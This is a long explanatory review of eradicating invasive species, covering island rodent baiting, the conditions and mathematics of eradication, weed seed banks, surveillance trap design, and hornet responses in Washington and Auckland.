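Early campaigns cleared rats from tiny islands, sometimes by accident. Towns and Broome describe how New Zealanders first tested baits to control rats, occasionally killing every rat on an island, and later planned campaigns on large islands. By 2001, crews were trying to eradicate Norway rats from an island more than a thousand times as large as the first islands cleared of that species about 40 years earlier.

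| Island | Baited | Area (hectares) | Rodents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First islands cleared of Norway rats | Around 1960 | About 10 or less | Norway rats |
| Codfish Island, New Zealand | 1998 | 1,396 | Pacific rats |
| Campbell Island, New Zealand | 2001 | 11,300 | Norway rats |
| Macquarie Island, Australia | 2011 | 12,800 | Ship rats and mice |
| South Georgia, first phase only | 2011 | 15,218 | Norway rats |

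Later phases on South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic, took the total treated area there to more than 100,000 hectares.

These operations were demanding because even a very low survival rate can leave rats alive on a large island. Suppose that an island has five rats per hectare and that each rat has a one in 1,000 chance of surviving the bait. On 10 hectares there are 50 rats, and the chance that none survives is 95 percent. On 10,000 hectares there are 50,000 rats, about 50 of them survive, and the operation is almost certain to fail. To regain a 95 percent chance of success, the crew would have to reduce each rat's chance of survival to one in a million. This calculation assumes that each rat survives or dies independently, but rats that share a missed cave or gully survive together. A single survivor also cannot restart a population unless it is a pregnant female. Still,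 the risk of failure grows with the number of rats, which is why planners who already expect to kill nearly every rat pay for overlapping swaths and another drop.

Crews kept their success rate up as they took on larger islands. Spatz and colleagues found that it stayed close to 88 percent from year to year, with a small improvement between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, while the area treated each year grew exponentially. In New Zealand, the 23 islands that crews baited from the air between 1985 and 1996 averaged about 160 hectares, and the 49 baited between 1997 and 2017 averaged about 650. Broome and colleagues count 107 New Zealand rat eradications that used aerial baiting with brodifacoum, of which only one may have failed.

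Aerial baiting has the best record of clearing rats from islands. *Factors associated with rodent eradication failure* (Holmes, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reports success in 96 percent of aerial operations against rats, 87 percent of those that scattered bait by hand, and 83 percent of those that used bait stations (boxes that rats enter to feed). The comparison was not controlled, and projects that can afford helicopters may be better planned in other ways. Hand baiting may also fail more often because a large island takes many people to cover, and one person who misses a patch can ruin the operation. Larger teams did fail more often. Bait-station projects were more likely to fail if managers stopped when signs of rats had dwindled, probably because the last few rats are hard to detect.

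### Why some operations fail

An operation can fail even if no rats arrive from outside. Some rats may never reach the bait or may prefer other food. A faulty batch may contain too little poison, or some rats may tolerate the dose. Holmes and colleagues consider faulty bait and tolerance less likely on islands, because manufacturers have to meet strict standards and island rats have rarely had the long exposure to poison that leads to resistance.

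Rat eradications succeeded in 81 percent of cases in the tropics and 92 percent elsewhere. To find out why, Holmes and colleagues collected detailed records of 216 operations, 31 of which had failed, and analysed them with random forests, a method that combines thousands of classification trees. Failure was most strongly associated with high average temperature, particularly above 24°C, and then with island area, particularly above 3,500 hectares. Farming, coconut palms and land crabs were also associated with failure.

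These factors fit what biologists know about rats. On a warm island, food may be available all year, so rats need the bait less and may breed in any month. Bait pellets land on the ground, but coconut palms give rats food and nesting sites above it. Land crabs eat large amounts of bait and suffer little harm, because anticoagulants are designed to kill mammals.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the biological case. Only five of the 85 aerial operations in the sample failed, and the model misclassified 5.8 percent of the operations, about the same error rate as a rule that always predicts success. Tropical islands also tend to have several of these features at once, and the sample was too small to test how they interact. The results are best read as a list of possible causes of failure.

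In 2011, helicopters spread poison bait over the 4,300 hectares of Henderson Island, an uninhabited British territory in the South Pacific, to eradicate its Pacific rats. Researchers had already measured how much bait the hermit crabs would take so that planners could allow for it. Most of the rats died, but enough survived to rebuild the population. Geneticists later estimated from the loss of genetic diversity that about 60 to 80 rats had survived, and found no sign that the survivors were resistant to the poison.

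Results also differ widely within the tropics. Weiss, Brescia and colleagues (2025), in *Invasive rodent eradications in French Pacific islands*, reviewed 85 attempts on 77 islands between 1982 and 2022. In New Caledonia and Wallis 90 percent succeeded, compared with 56 percent in French Polynesia. Crews used the poison brodifacoum in 97 percent of all the operations, and all three places are warm, so neither the choice of poison nor a warm climate can explain the gap. The most obvious difference is size, since the islands in New Caledonia and Wallis were smaller than 60 hectares and those in French Polynesia were larger. But the territories differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to size. The New Caledonian successes may also be less secure, because 76 percent of the operations there had no measures to prevent reinvasion.

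Mice are hard to eradicate in cold climates as well. In 2021 a helicopter operation failed to remove them from Gough Island, a South Atlantic island of about 6,500 hectares where they attack seabirds. In 2023 another attempt, on Midway Atoll in the Hawaiian archipelago, was reported to have failed. Island size does not explain these failures, since the campaign on Macquarie removed mice from an area about twice as large as Gough. Mice tolerate anticoagulants better than rats do, and they move over smaller areas, so a gap in the bait that a rat would cross in a night could contain a mouse's entire range. Either factor could leave survivors, but neither explains why the same general method worked on Macquarie and not on Gough.

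### Marion Island and other plans

Removing mice from Marion Island, a South African possession in the southern Indian Ocean, would be a much larger test. The island covers 30,000 hectares, and its mice arrived with sealers in the early nineteenth century (Wolfaardt and Makhado 2024, *An update on the Mouse-Free Marion (MFM) Project*). They now attack even adult albatrosses. The Mouse-Free Marion project postponed its baiting operation to review the failures on Gough and Midway. Wolfaardt and Makhado's 2026 update gives 2029 as the new target, provided that the project obtains the necessary permits and the rest of its funding. By early 2026 it had secured about 60 percent of the total, according to Bizcommunity's *Swiss foundation pledges $10m to the Mouse-Free Marion Project*.

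Much of the Mouse-Free Marion project's preparation concerns whether every mouse will find bait. Using smaller pellets puts more of them on the ground without adding weight to ship and fly. A kilogram contains 500 standard 2-gram pellets, 714 shorter 1.4-gram pellets, or 1,000 pellets of 1 gram. A narrow 0.6-gram pellet shattered in the spinner and drifted in the wind, so the project rejected it. The 1.4-gram pellet did well in helicopter tests in New Zealand, and the project planned further tests of the 1-gram one.

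In a field trial on the island in May 2025, mice in a lowland plot ate the bait quickly and carried some of it away to store, but their numbers did not fall to zero, probably because mice moved in from the untreated land around the plot. In August, when there were fewer mice, they took much less bait. A larger trial, planned for April and May 2027, will cover 1,050 hectares from the coast to the bare ground 7 kilometres inland, with two applications of bait. For the full operation, the project intends to bait the island's caves, lava tunnels and field huts by hand, according to *Increasing the confidence of eradicating the island's albatross-killing mice*, an article from ACAP, the international agreement that protects albatrosses and petrels.

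New Zealand is planning an even larger campaign against mice, feral pigs and feral cats on 46,000-hectare Auckland Island. The two projects are testing the new pellets together. *The Mouse-Free Marion Project continued to spread the word during 2026* (Cooper, 2026) describes a workshop on the difficulties of eradicating mice, held at an international conference on island invasives in New Zealand in February 2026.

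### Why old populations are not harder to remove

If the mice on Marion prove difficult to remove, it will be because of their number and habits, not because they have been there for two centuries. Pacific rats reached New Zealand with Polynesian settlers some 700 years ago and had probably lived on Little Barrier Island for much of that time, but a single project removed them in 2004. Once the rats had filled the island's 3,083 hectares, the area to be treated stopped growing. A weed or an insect on a continent can keep spreading until it runs out of suitable habitat, so each year of delay can add to that area.

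Aerial baiting reaches the whole rat population within days or weeks, which leaves too little time for births to make up for the deaths. If crews cleared the island piece by piece, rats from untreated land would resettle the cleared ground even with a closed boundary, as mice apparently did in the Marion trial. Crews also don't have to locate every individual, a task that defeats many weed campaigns. They need to know only where rats could live, because the rats find the bait. Mammals also have no equivalent of a seed bank that could restart the population years after the last animal has died.

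Islands that meet all these conditions are unusually favourable cases, so their success rates are a poor guide to eradicating invaders on open land. Where the boundary is temporary, delay can make eradication harder. On South Georgia, glaciers divided the rats into separate populations, which allowed the South Georgia Heritage Trust to bait one zone at a time between 2011 and 2015 without rats moving back into the cleared areas. But the glaciers were retreating. If the trust had waited until the ice no longer reached the sea, rats could have walked along the beaches between zones, and crews would have had to treat a much larger area at once.

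## Judging whether a population can be eradicated

Poisoning rats on a remote island works because the bait kills them faster than they can breed, it reaches every one of them, and no others arrive from outside. Bomford and O'Brien's *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* treats these as three conditions any eradication must meet, and most later checklists extend this list. By their account, when they wrote in the mid-1990s, nobody had ever eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from a continent.

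### Six conditions

Bomford and O'Brien add three desirable conditions, which determine whether eradication is better than permanent control. Managers should be able to detect the animals at low density, the benefits should justify the extra cost, and the public and the law should allow the work. The table gives their verdicts on three Australian cases, with the essential conditions first.

| Condition | Feral goats, whole mainland | Rabbits, whole mainland | Foxes, one reserve |
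|---|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces increase at every density | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| No immigration | No | Yes | Unclear |
| All breeding animals at risk | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Detectable at low density | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Benefits favour eradication over control | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Suitable social and political setting | Unclear | Probably | Yes |

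Feral goats don't meet the condition of no immigration because domestic goats keep escaping. The sea keeps new rabbits out, but nobody can find and kill the last ones across a continent. In Yathong Nature Reserve, which covers 20,400 hectares in New South Wales, managers believed they had removed every resident fox. The initial baiting cost 18,000 Australian dollars. Stopping young foxes from moving in from the surrounding country then cost about 16,000 dollars a year, so the program was close to permanent control.

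Whether eradication meets the condition on benefits depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a future cost or benefit for each year until it occurs. In an example from Bomford and O'Brien, a campaign costs 16 dollars per hectare a year for ten years, and eradication then brings benefits of 8 dollars per hectare every year. Without discounting, the campaign breaks even after 30 years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it never breaks even, because the costs are worth about 98 dollars today and the benefits about 31.

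### Which conditions are absolute

Byrom and Parkes, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, keep the same three critical conditions and list four desirable ones, including that the campaign should do no net harm. Removing possums alone, for example, may let rats multiply and kill more birds. Other lists include the clear authority and lasting commitment that Simberloff asked for.

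Whether individuals must be found before they can be killed depends on the method. Bait can kill rats that no one has detected, but a weed crew using hand tools or a sprayer can kill only the plants it finds. Even when a method can kill undetected individuals, managers need some way of finding survivors to know whether to stop.

The requirement that immigration be prevented is not absolute if managers are willing to pay for repeated eradications. Of California's 27 successful insect eradications up to the mid-1980s, 15 were of the oriental fruit fly. Each removal succeeded, but the state never got the permanent end to costs that makes eradication attractive.

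None of these lists strictly requires a small infested area, although eradication becomes less likely as the area grows. Panetta and Timmins (2004), in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, accept 1,000 hectares of gross area as a rough limit for weeds, though crews may be able to clear more if the plant is easy to see, matures slowly and has short-lived seeds. For some weeds of natural ecosystems, the limit may be nearer 100 hectares. Panetta and Timmins score most other traits by how much effort they add.

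Managers can rarely answer every question about feasibility at the start. During New Zealand's successful campaign to eradicate the great white butterfly, which threatened native cresses, advisers repeatedly scored nine conditions for eradication as not met, marginally met or substantially met. The scores improved even as the butterfly's known range grew, because the advisers were learning that crews could find and kill it. They concluded that it can be reasonable to start before most conditions are met, provided that managers decide in advance what would make them stop. They thought that all the conditions except a small area and a favourable cost-benefit analysis would have to be substantially met by the end.

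### The fraction a campaign must remove

The condition that removal must outpace increase can be put as a formula. Suppose that a population multiplies by *g* in each breeding cycle, and that a campaign removes a fraction *p* of it per cycle. Out of *N* individuals, (1 − *p*)*N* survive, and they multiply to *g*(1 − *p*)*N*. The population shrinks only if *g*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that

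*p* > 1 − 1/*g*.

A population that doubles each cycle shrinks only if the campaign removes more than 50 percent of it each time. If it grows tenfold, the campaign has to remove more than 90 percent. Bomford and O'Brien cite yearly increases after culling of 20 percent for feral horses and 86 percent for feral pigs, so a campaign would have to remove more than 17 percent of the horses or 46 percent of the pigs each year.

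A campaign that barely exceeds the threshold takes a long time. If a population of 10,000 doubles each cycle and crews remove 60 percent, it falls by a fifth per cycle and takes 42 cycles to drop below one individual. At 90 percent removal, it takes six cycles.

The harder requirement is to stay above the threshold as the animals become scarce. Hunters who shoot 60 percent of a dense herd may shoot only 40 percent of a sparse one. If the herd doubles between hunts, it stops shrinking at the density where they shoot half. The ecologist Graeme Caughley, whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, wrote that most attempts at elimination had become "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting."

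The proportion of a population that must be removed each year can also rise during a campaign. On New Zealand's Raoul Island, eradicating goats took 12 years. As the herd shrank, the vegetation recovered, and the surviving goats had more to eat and doubled their birth rate. Hunters then had to remove twice the proportion each year, while the goats were learning to avoid them and their dogs. Finding the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days on an island of less than 3,000 hectares.

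Changing the method can keep the removal rate up. Hunters fit a goat with a radio collar and follow it to the remnant herd it joins. This does not work on less sociable animals such as pigs. On Kapiti Island, trained dogs found the possums that trappers could no longer catch.

Fast-breeding species can be eradicated. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, large rodents that breed quickly but disperse slowly. It failed to eradicate mink, which breed much more slowly but travel much farther. Animals that leave the treated area escape removal, however high the removal rate is inside it.

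### The chance that none escape

Exceeding the threshold makes a population shrink, but the campaign must still get the last individual. The calculation for rats on islands of different sizes has a general form. If each of *N* individuals escapes with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that none does is (1 − *s*)^*N*. When *s* is small, this is very close to e^(−*sN*), where *sN* is the expected number of escapes. If one individual in 10,000 escapes, the results are:

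| Individuals | Expected escapes | Chance that none escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

An increase from 1,000 to 10,000 individuals divides the odds of success by about 16, and a further increase to 100,000 divides them by nearly 13,000. The odds fall far less steeply in real campaigns. In the insect record, each tenfold increase in area divided them by only 1.3.

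The formula covers only one attempt, but managers can repeat the operation if survivors turn up, as Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* notes. If ten of the 100,000 individuals escape and multiply to 100 before the second round, the chance that none escapes this time is 99 percent, provided they are no harder to kill than before. The chance is much lower if the ten survived because they avoid the bait.

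Individuals that escape a campaign tend to do so for the same reason, so the success rate need not fall as sites get larger. If four campaigns in five use a method that reaches every individual, and the fifth has a flaw that leaves survivors on a site of any size, the success rate is 80 percent at both 10 hectares and 10,000. The recorded success rate for large campaigns is also higher because agencies mostly attempt those they think will succeed.

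Finally, not every survivor founds a new population. If each has only a one in ten chance of doing so, the exponent shrinks tenfold, and the chance of success with 100,000 individuals rises from almost nil to 37 percent. The databases of past campaigns record areas and outcomes but not numbers of survivors, so nobody can tell from them how much each of these explanations contributes.

### Allee effects

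Small remnants sometimes die out because of an Allee effect, a fall in a population's growth rate as its numbers fall. The usual example is a shortage of mates. A population that would double if every female mated shrinks when fewer than half of them do, while one that would grow tenfold shrinks only when fewer than one in ten do. The population size below which it shrinks is called the Allee threshold, and a population below it tends towards extinction without further treatment.

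Liebhold and Tobin (2008), in *Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management*, recommend either pushing a new population below its Allee threshold or raising the threshold. Agencies can raise it by releasing sterile males or by mating disruption, which fills the air with a synthetic sex pheromone so that males cannot find females. Blackwood, Berec and colleagues (2012), in *Bioeconomic synergy between tactics for insect eradication in the presence of Allee effects*, modelled a campaign that combined pesticide with mating disruption and found that it achieved eradication sooner than either tactic alone. The pesticide thins the population, which makes each remaining female harder to find. Adding predators cost more for a similar result.

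In California, a campaign against a South African worm that lives on the shells of abalone and snails used a related threshold. The worm, which had escaped from an abalone farm, could spread only where suitable snails lived close together. Volunteers removed 1.6 million large snails, and the farm screened its outflow. Researchers then watched healthy snails at the site for two years and found no new infections. The result fits the theory, but removing the snails also removed many of the worms, so falling below the threshold may not be the only reason infections stopped.

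There is better evidence that Allee effects exist than on how much they help a particular campaign. The gypsy moth groups that die out on their own in western North America may have lacked mates, but some of the sites may have been unsuitable. Bomford and O'Brien note that the minimum viable population is unknown for most pests, and that a single fertile pair may sometimes be enough. On Henderson Island, the survivors were enough for the population to recover. Plants that fertilise themselves or regrow from fragments need no mate. It would be unwise to stop a campaign early in the hope that an Allee effect will eliminate the remaining population.

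### Seed banks

A seed bank makes eradication harder because herbicide sprayed on leaves does not reach buried seeds, so at any one time part of the population is not at risk. Crews can still put the whole population at risk over time if they kill every new plant before it sets seed, year after year, until the seed bank runs out.

Panetta, Cacho and colleagues, in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*, calculated how long it would take to eradicate two weeds in Australia, branched broomrape (a crop parasite) and chromolaena (a tropical shrub). Their model treats a patch as active in any year when crews find a plant, and as monitored in other years. A patch counts as eradicated after 12 consecutive years without a broomrape plant, or seven for chromolaena. If crews find a new plant, the patch becomes active again and the count restarts.

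| | Branched broomrape | Chromolaena |
|---|---|---|
| Gross infested area in 2008 (hectares) | 7,450 | 14,778 |
| Share of that area under watch | 78% | 10% |
| Active patches moving to watch each year | 41 to 85% | 5 to 14% |
| Further years needed, best conceivable performance | 22 | 23 |
| Further years needed, performance up to 2008 | 62 | 248 |

Seeds explain the minimum of about two decades, but not the 248 years. Crews visited some chromolaena patches irregularly, which probably let plants reproduce there. The plant takes at least four months to mature, so regular visits would have given crews time to act before then. Broomrape sets seed within two weeks of emerging. Crews could not search the whole area that quickly, so they mainly tried to deprive broomrape of host plants. The programme's weakness was that some patches relapsed. The two long forecasts are rough because they extend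 about nine years of records over many decades and assume that no undiscovered patches remain.

Agencies can sometimes kill the seeds directly. Fumigating soil with methyl bromide kills broomrape seeds, but it cost about 20,000 Australian dollars per hectare, or 149 million for the whole infested area. The programme planned to wait until only about 200 hectares remained and then fumigate them all for about 4 million dollars, roughly a year's budget. According to the model, this could cut 20 years from a 50-year programme.

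The evidence that long-lived seeds slow eradication is fairly strong, because it comes from both plant biology and field records. *Elimination of plants at the site scale*, a summary of a 2014 analysis by Europe's plant protection organisation (EPPO), lists seed longevity among the factors that influenced whether crews cleared a site. Infestation size and the distance at which searchers can spot the plant also mattered, while climate, land use and general accessibility were relatively unimportant. Witchweed, a crop parasite, is an exception. Workers in the United States cleared an infestation in about three years by injecting ethylene gas into the soil to make the seeds germinate, then preventing the seedlings from reproducing. Broomrape seeds, however, do not respond to ethylene.

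### The emerald ash borer

The emerald ash borer, a green beetle from East Asia, met almost none of these conditions in North America. Its larvae feed under the bark of ash trees and usually kill the trees within a few years. Scientists identified it in 2002 around Detroit and across the river in Windsor, Ontario. Tree rings later indicated that it had probably arrived in the early to mid-1990s, so it had been spreading for most of a decade.

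Detectability was the first condition to fail, and its failure undermined the essential ones. An ash tree can look healthy for years while larvae feed inside it, and officials had no strong pheromone trap for finding adults. They therefore relied largely on dying branches and exit holes, which are signs of an advanced attack. Felling and chipping a tree destroys the larvae in it and could in principle have put every beetle at risk, but it threatened only those in trees that officials knew were infested or happened to fell.

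Crews tried to allow for this by felling every ash within about 800 metres of an infested tree. Ontario went further and cleared a strip roughly 10 kilometres wide between two lakes, but the beetle soon turned up on the far side. Crews could not remove the beetles as fast as they multiplied, because they were breeding in trees outside the cleared zones. The condition on immigration was not met either. Most of the beetles fly only short distances, but people carried them much farther in firewood and nursery trees, creating the isolated colonies that Liebhold and Tobin describe as typical of insect invasions.

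The size of the infestation also made eradication unlikely. By the time the campaign was under way, millions of ash trees around Detroit were dead or dying. If a million trees held only 100 beetles each, a method that missed one beetle in a million would have left 100 alive.

A smaller infestation in Maryland offered much better odds of eradication. In 2003 a nursery there received infested trees from Michigan, and officials discovered the shipment within months. They destroyed the nursery stock and nearby ash trees, but surveyors found the beetle in the area again in 2006. Responding quickly was not enough because nobody could tell which trees still held larvae.

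The remaining conditions for eradicating the emerald ash borer were mixed. Ash trees lined city streets and supported a timber trade, so the potential benefits were large, but felling healthy trees was expensive and unpopular, and money ran short. The beetle has since reached more than 35 states. In January 2021 the US Department of Agriculture ended its domestic quarantine and turned to releasing parasitic wasps that attack the beetle's eggs and larvae.

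## Finding an invader early and mapping how far it has spread

The emerald ash borer spread for most of a decade before anyone identified it. Agencies try to find invaders sooner with baited traps, site searches, tests for DNA in the environment and reports from the public. Most agencies combine several methods because each misses some invaders that another would find.

### Traps, searches, DNA and the public

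Baited traps suit large areas because one crew can look after many of them. *Designing efficient surveys* (Berec, Kean and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost of trapping gypsy moths at about 50 dollars a trap each year. For wood-boring and bark beetles in New Zealand, *Designing cost-efficient surveillance strategies for early detection of invasive species* (Epanchin-Niell, Brockerhoff and colleagues, 2013) estimates 328 to 633 US dollars, including lures, maintenance and identifying the catch.

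A trap can fail even when the insect is nearby. In late 2025, officials in Auckland, New Zealand, were looking for the yellow-legged hornet, an Asian species that preys on honey bees. They set more than 180 traps where they had found females and checked the traps daily but caught nothing, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Hornet tracking continues after Auckland detections*, while crews kept finding queens by other means. To help determine whether an empty trap means that the insect is absent or only that the trap missed it, Bau and Cardé (2016) simulated gypsy moth trapping in *Simulation modeling to interpret the captures of moths in pheromone-baited traps*.

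People searching on foot need no lure, but the work takes far more labour. By 20 January 2026 Auckland crews had made over 8,300 property visits, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Hornet tracking technology proving effective* (2026). They could still overlook the larger nests that hornets build high in trees in summer. Ground searches make most sense once another method has narrowed the area. *Estimating eradication probabilities and trade-offs* similarly found, using simulated campaigns, that more sensitive surveillance of the whole region can greatly reduce the area that needs local searching and treatment.

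Environmental DNA is genetic material that organisms shed into water, soil or air. In August 2026 New Zealand scientists announced that they would test Auckland's waterways for hornet DNA, the country's first use of the method in a response to an invasive insect. Andrew Pugh, who leads the trial, said in *Using DNA clues to trace invasive hornets* (Ilanko, 2026) that the technique had already detected pest wasps and could help crews find nests or decide where to put traps. Streams carry material away from its source, so a positive sample would narrow the search to a stretch of land upstream but not to a particular tree. A negative sample would be weak evidence against nests far from water, and another researcher quoted in the article suggested sampling the air in such places.

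Members of the public search for free, in places that officials rarely visit. Cacho, Spring and colleagues (2010), in *Allocating surveillance effort in the management of invasive species*, argue that their chance finds may be critical when an invader is scarce, because an agency can spend large sums searching and find nothing. The expense comes from checking the public's reports. Aucklanders had reported 10,270 suspected hornets by late January 2026, but only a small number were hornets, according to RNZ's *More yellow-legged hornet queens found in Auckland* (2026). People are also much more likely to notice large, striking insects near their homes than a small beetle under the bark of a forest tree.

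### How many traps to set

More traps cost more every year, but they find infestations while these are small and cheap to remove. Rebecca Epanchin-Niell, an economist, and her co-authors built a model that balances the two costs. New infestations start at random places, at an average rate of *b* a year, and each grows as a circle. Managers set *d* traps per square kilometre, also at random. A trap inside an infestation detects it with probability *y*, called the trap's sensitivity. If the infestation covers *a* square kilometres, the chance that at least one trap detects it in a given year is

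*P* = 1 − exp(−*d* · *a* · *y*).

The product *d* · *a* · *y* is the average number of traps that would detect an infestation. Crews try to eradicate any infestation they detect if the attempt is worth its cost, and the rest grow for another year. The best trap density minimises the expected total cost of trapping, eradication and damage.

This example uses values from Berec and colleagues' version for gypsy moths. A region of 100 by 100 kilometres gets one new infestation a year, and the radius of each grows by 1.5 kilometres a year. A trap costs 50 dollars a year, and eradication costs 30,000 dollars per square kilometre. We assume that every trap inside an infestation detects it, that eradication always works, and that the insects do no other damage.

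A one-year-old infestation covers 7.1 square kilometres and costs about 212,000 dollars to remove. At two years old, it covers four times the area and costs about 848,000 dollars. With 1,000 traps, or 0.1 per square kilometre, an average of 0.71 traps fall inside a one-year-old infestation, so the chance of finding it is 1 − exp(−0.71), or 51 percent. Most of the others are found a year later, at the higher cost. Repeating the calculation for other numbers of traps gives the following average yearly costs.

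| Traps | Chance of finding an infestation in its first year | Trapping (thousand dollars) | Eradication (thousand dollars) | Total (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13% | 10 | 1,521 | 1,531 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 50 | 557 | 607 |
| 2,000 | 76% | 100 | 368 | 468 |
| 3,100 | 89% | 155 | 283 | 438 |
| 5,000 | 97% | 250 | 231 | 481 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 500 | 213 | 713 |

The total cost is lowest at about 3,100 traps, or one for every 3.2 square kilometres. Berec and colleagues found an optimum of 3,170 randomly placed traps in their simulations with the same growth rate. Any number between 2,000 and 5,000 keeps the cost within about 10 percent of the minimum, so a manager doesn't need to know the inputs precisely. The arrangement of the traps also mattered little in most of their simulations. The sensitivity of the traps matters much more. If each trap inside an infestation had only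 a 20 percent chance of detecting it, the optimum would rise to about 6,000 traps and the total cost to about 800,000 dollars a year.

Trying to detect every infestation in its first year would be impractical for a species that starts slowly. In the main version of Berec and colleagues' model, a gypsy moth colony has a radius of only about half a metre after one year because of its Allee effect, and detecting all such colonies would take nearly 22 billion traps. Detecting all five-year-old colonies, which have a radius of 1.25 kilometres, would take 3,136 traps if the traps were perfectly sensitive and stood in a regular grid.

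Epanchin-Niell and colleagues applied their model to beetles arriving at four New Zealand ports. They allowed for failed eradications, since only 13 of 34 past programmes against wood-boring insects with a known outcome had succeeded. The optimal plan used just over 10,000 traps a year for 30 years, at a cost of 54 million US dollars in present value. It cut expected costs and damage by 39 percent, from 776 million dollars without trapping to 476 million. Even 50 to 1,000 traps saved between 69 and 227 million. Trapping was densest at the port of Tauranga, although Auckland faced twice the expected damage, because the damage at Tauranga fell within a much smaller area.

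Many of the inputs were the researchers' best guesses, including trap sensitivity and the rate at which new beetles arrive. Trapping still paid for itself when they changed one assumption at a time, but that does not show whether it would if several were wrong together.

More traps are not optimal in every model. *To sample or eradicate?* (2008), a study of gypsy moths, found that two US states were setting far more traps than its optimum, perhaps because officials were averse to risk. The best trap density was highest for infestations that grow at a moderate rate, because slow ones stay cheap to remove and fast ones soon become easy to find. However, the model assumes that managers must find and eradicate every infestation by the end of the programme. If infestations left unnoticed for long enough may become impossible to eradicate, some of the states' extra trapping could be sensible. *The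 economic benefit of time-varying surveillance effort for invasive species management* examines whether another common assumption, that managers spend the same amount every year, leads models to undervalue early searching.

### Delimitation

Officials can't tell from a single find how large an area to treat, so they search outward from it until a margin with no finds surrounds all the finds. For gypsy moths, agencies typically start with a sparse grid of traps. Where a trap catches a moth, they return the next year with a denser grid to find the edges of the colony, and treat the area the year after.

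The margin has to be wider than the distance the invader could have travelled unnoticed. An insect that spreads 1.5 kilometres a year and may have been present for three years could be 4.5 kilometres from where it started. Widening the margin soon becomes expensive. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Hornet surveillance zone to expand* reports that in December 2025, on the advice of independent experts, officials in Auckland extended their surveillance zone from 5 to 11 kilometres around hornet finds. Around a single find, that increases the area nearly fivefold, from 79 to 380 square kilometres. No practical margin is wide enough for an insect that people carry in firewood or a caravan, so investigators also have to trace where goods and vehicles went.

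Finding no invaders at the edge of the search area is good evidence that none are there only if the search would probably have found them. In January 2026 Auckland had 965 traps in its wider zone, or about 2.5 per square kilometre if spread evenly over 380 square kilometres. Suppose that hornets forage within 500 metres of an undiscovered nest, and that each trap in that range has a 20 percent chance of catching one. On average two traps would be in range, and the chance that no trap catches a hornet would be exp(−0.4), or 67 percent. The crews also relied on ground searches and public reports, which improved their chances of finding a nest.

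One missed patch can undo a campaign because it goes on reproducing after crews have treated the rest. Phil Lester, an entomologist quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *No queens*, estimated that each hornet nest would produce 70 to 80 new queens. The whole Auckland response found 77 queens, so one overlooked nest could have replaced them all, although many young queens would die over winter. Most of the weed programmes that New Zealand's conservation department abandoned were also dropped because the infestation had not been fully mapped.

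### The northern giant hornet in Washington State

The northern giant hornet, an Asian species about five centimetres long, can kill a honey bee colony in under 90 minutes. In 2019 a homeowner in Whatcom County, Washington, found a dead one on the doormat and saw similar insects flying away. According to the Washington Invasive Species Council's *Northern giant hornet*, the homeowner posted about it on Reddit, where other users advised reporting it. Officials confirmed the species that December.

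They then had to find the nests, which were inside hollow alder trees. Entomologists caught live hornets, attached small radio transmitters to them and followed the signals as the insects flew home. A tagged hornet led them to the first nest in October 2020, and they found three more in August and September 2021. According to The Packer, a trade newspaper, crews removed a nest by vacuuming up the adults that came out to defend it, filling the cavity with carbon dioxide, sealing the entrance and felling the tree.

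State workers and residents continued trapping in Whatcom County through 2024 without catching another hornet. On 18 December 2024, the state and federal agriculture departments declared the species eradicated from the United States, after the required three years without a detection. Half of the confirmed detections had come from the public. Crews may have missed a nest that died out on its own.

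### The yellow-legged hornet in Auckland

Officials in Auckland dealt with many more nests. Their response began on 17 October 2025, when they found a lone queen building a nest in the suburb of Glenfield. They soon found three more queens, one of them about 1.3 kilometres away. RNZ (2025) reported that by 11 December they had destroyed more than 30 queens and 22 nests, and had searched over 3,500 properties within 200 metres of confirmed finds. Genetic tests showed that the hornets were closely related, which suggested a single small population.

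Crews began radio tracking once there were workers to follow. They lured workers to a feeding station and watched them leave to estimate the distance to the nest. They then fitted some with transmitters weighing less than 160 milligrams and followed them home with a receiver. Drones with thermal cameras helped pinpoint the nest. The method had found three nests by 20 January 2026. In one week in March, crews located and treated 17 nests, bringing the total to 127, according to *Biosecurity responses update* (2026) from KVH, New Zealand's kiwifruit biosecurity organisation. Rangers in Cork, Ireland, used the same approach in autumn 2026 and found a nest about a week after a member of the public photographed a hornet, according to The Irish Times' *Asian hornets’ nest located in Cork after tiny trackers were fixed* (2026).

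Some experts doubted that the hornets were still contained in Auckland, and in late January crews found nests in two suburbs bordering the original area, according to the NZ Herald. The farthest known find was about 6 kilometres from the first, outside a 5-kilometre circle around that site alone. Autumn was the most dangerous time because nests then switch from producing workers to producing queens, which mate, leave and hibernate under bark or in woodpiles. Traps and searchers are unlikely to find the queens until they emerge in spring.

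Nobody has found a hornet there since April 2026. By spring the total had reached 77 queens and 133 nests, and the public had sent in more than 18,200 reports, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Situation update* (2026). The government had provided NZ$12 million for the response by April. Crews searched more intensively from September, when any surviving queens would start new nests. New Zealand can declare the hornet eradicated only after two years of surveillance without a find.

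## Choosing between eradication, containment and long-term control

When searches show that an invader has spread further than hoped, officials have to decide whether to keep trying to eradicate it. Hester and Bland (2024), in *Prepare, Respond, and Recover*, describe three alternatives. Containment can be full, or partial if it only slows the spread. Impact reduction, their term for long-term control, often relies on biological control, the release of a natural enemy such as a parasitic wasp. Mitigation leaves the invader alone and protects whatever it threatens, such as a rare native species.

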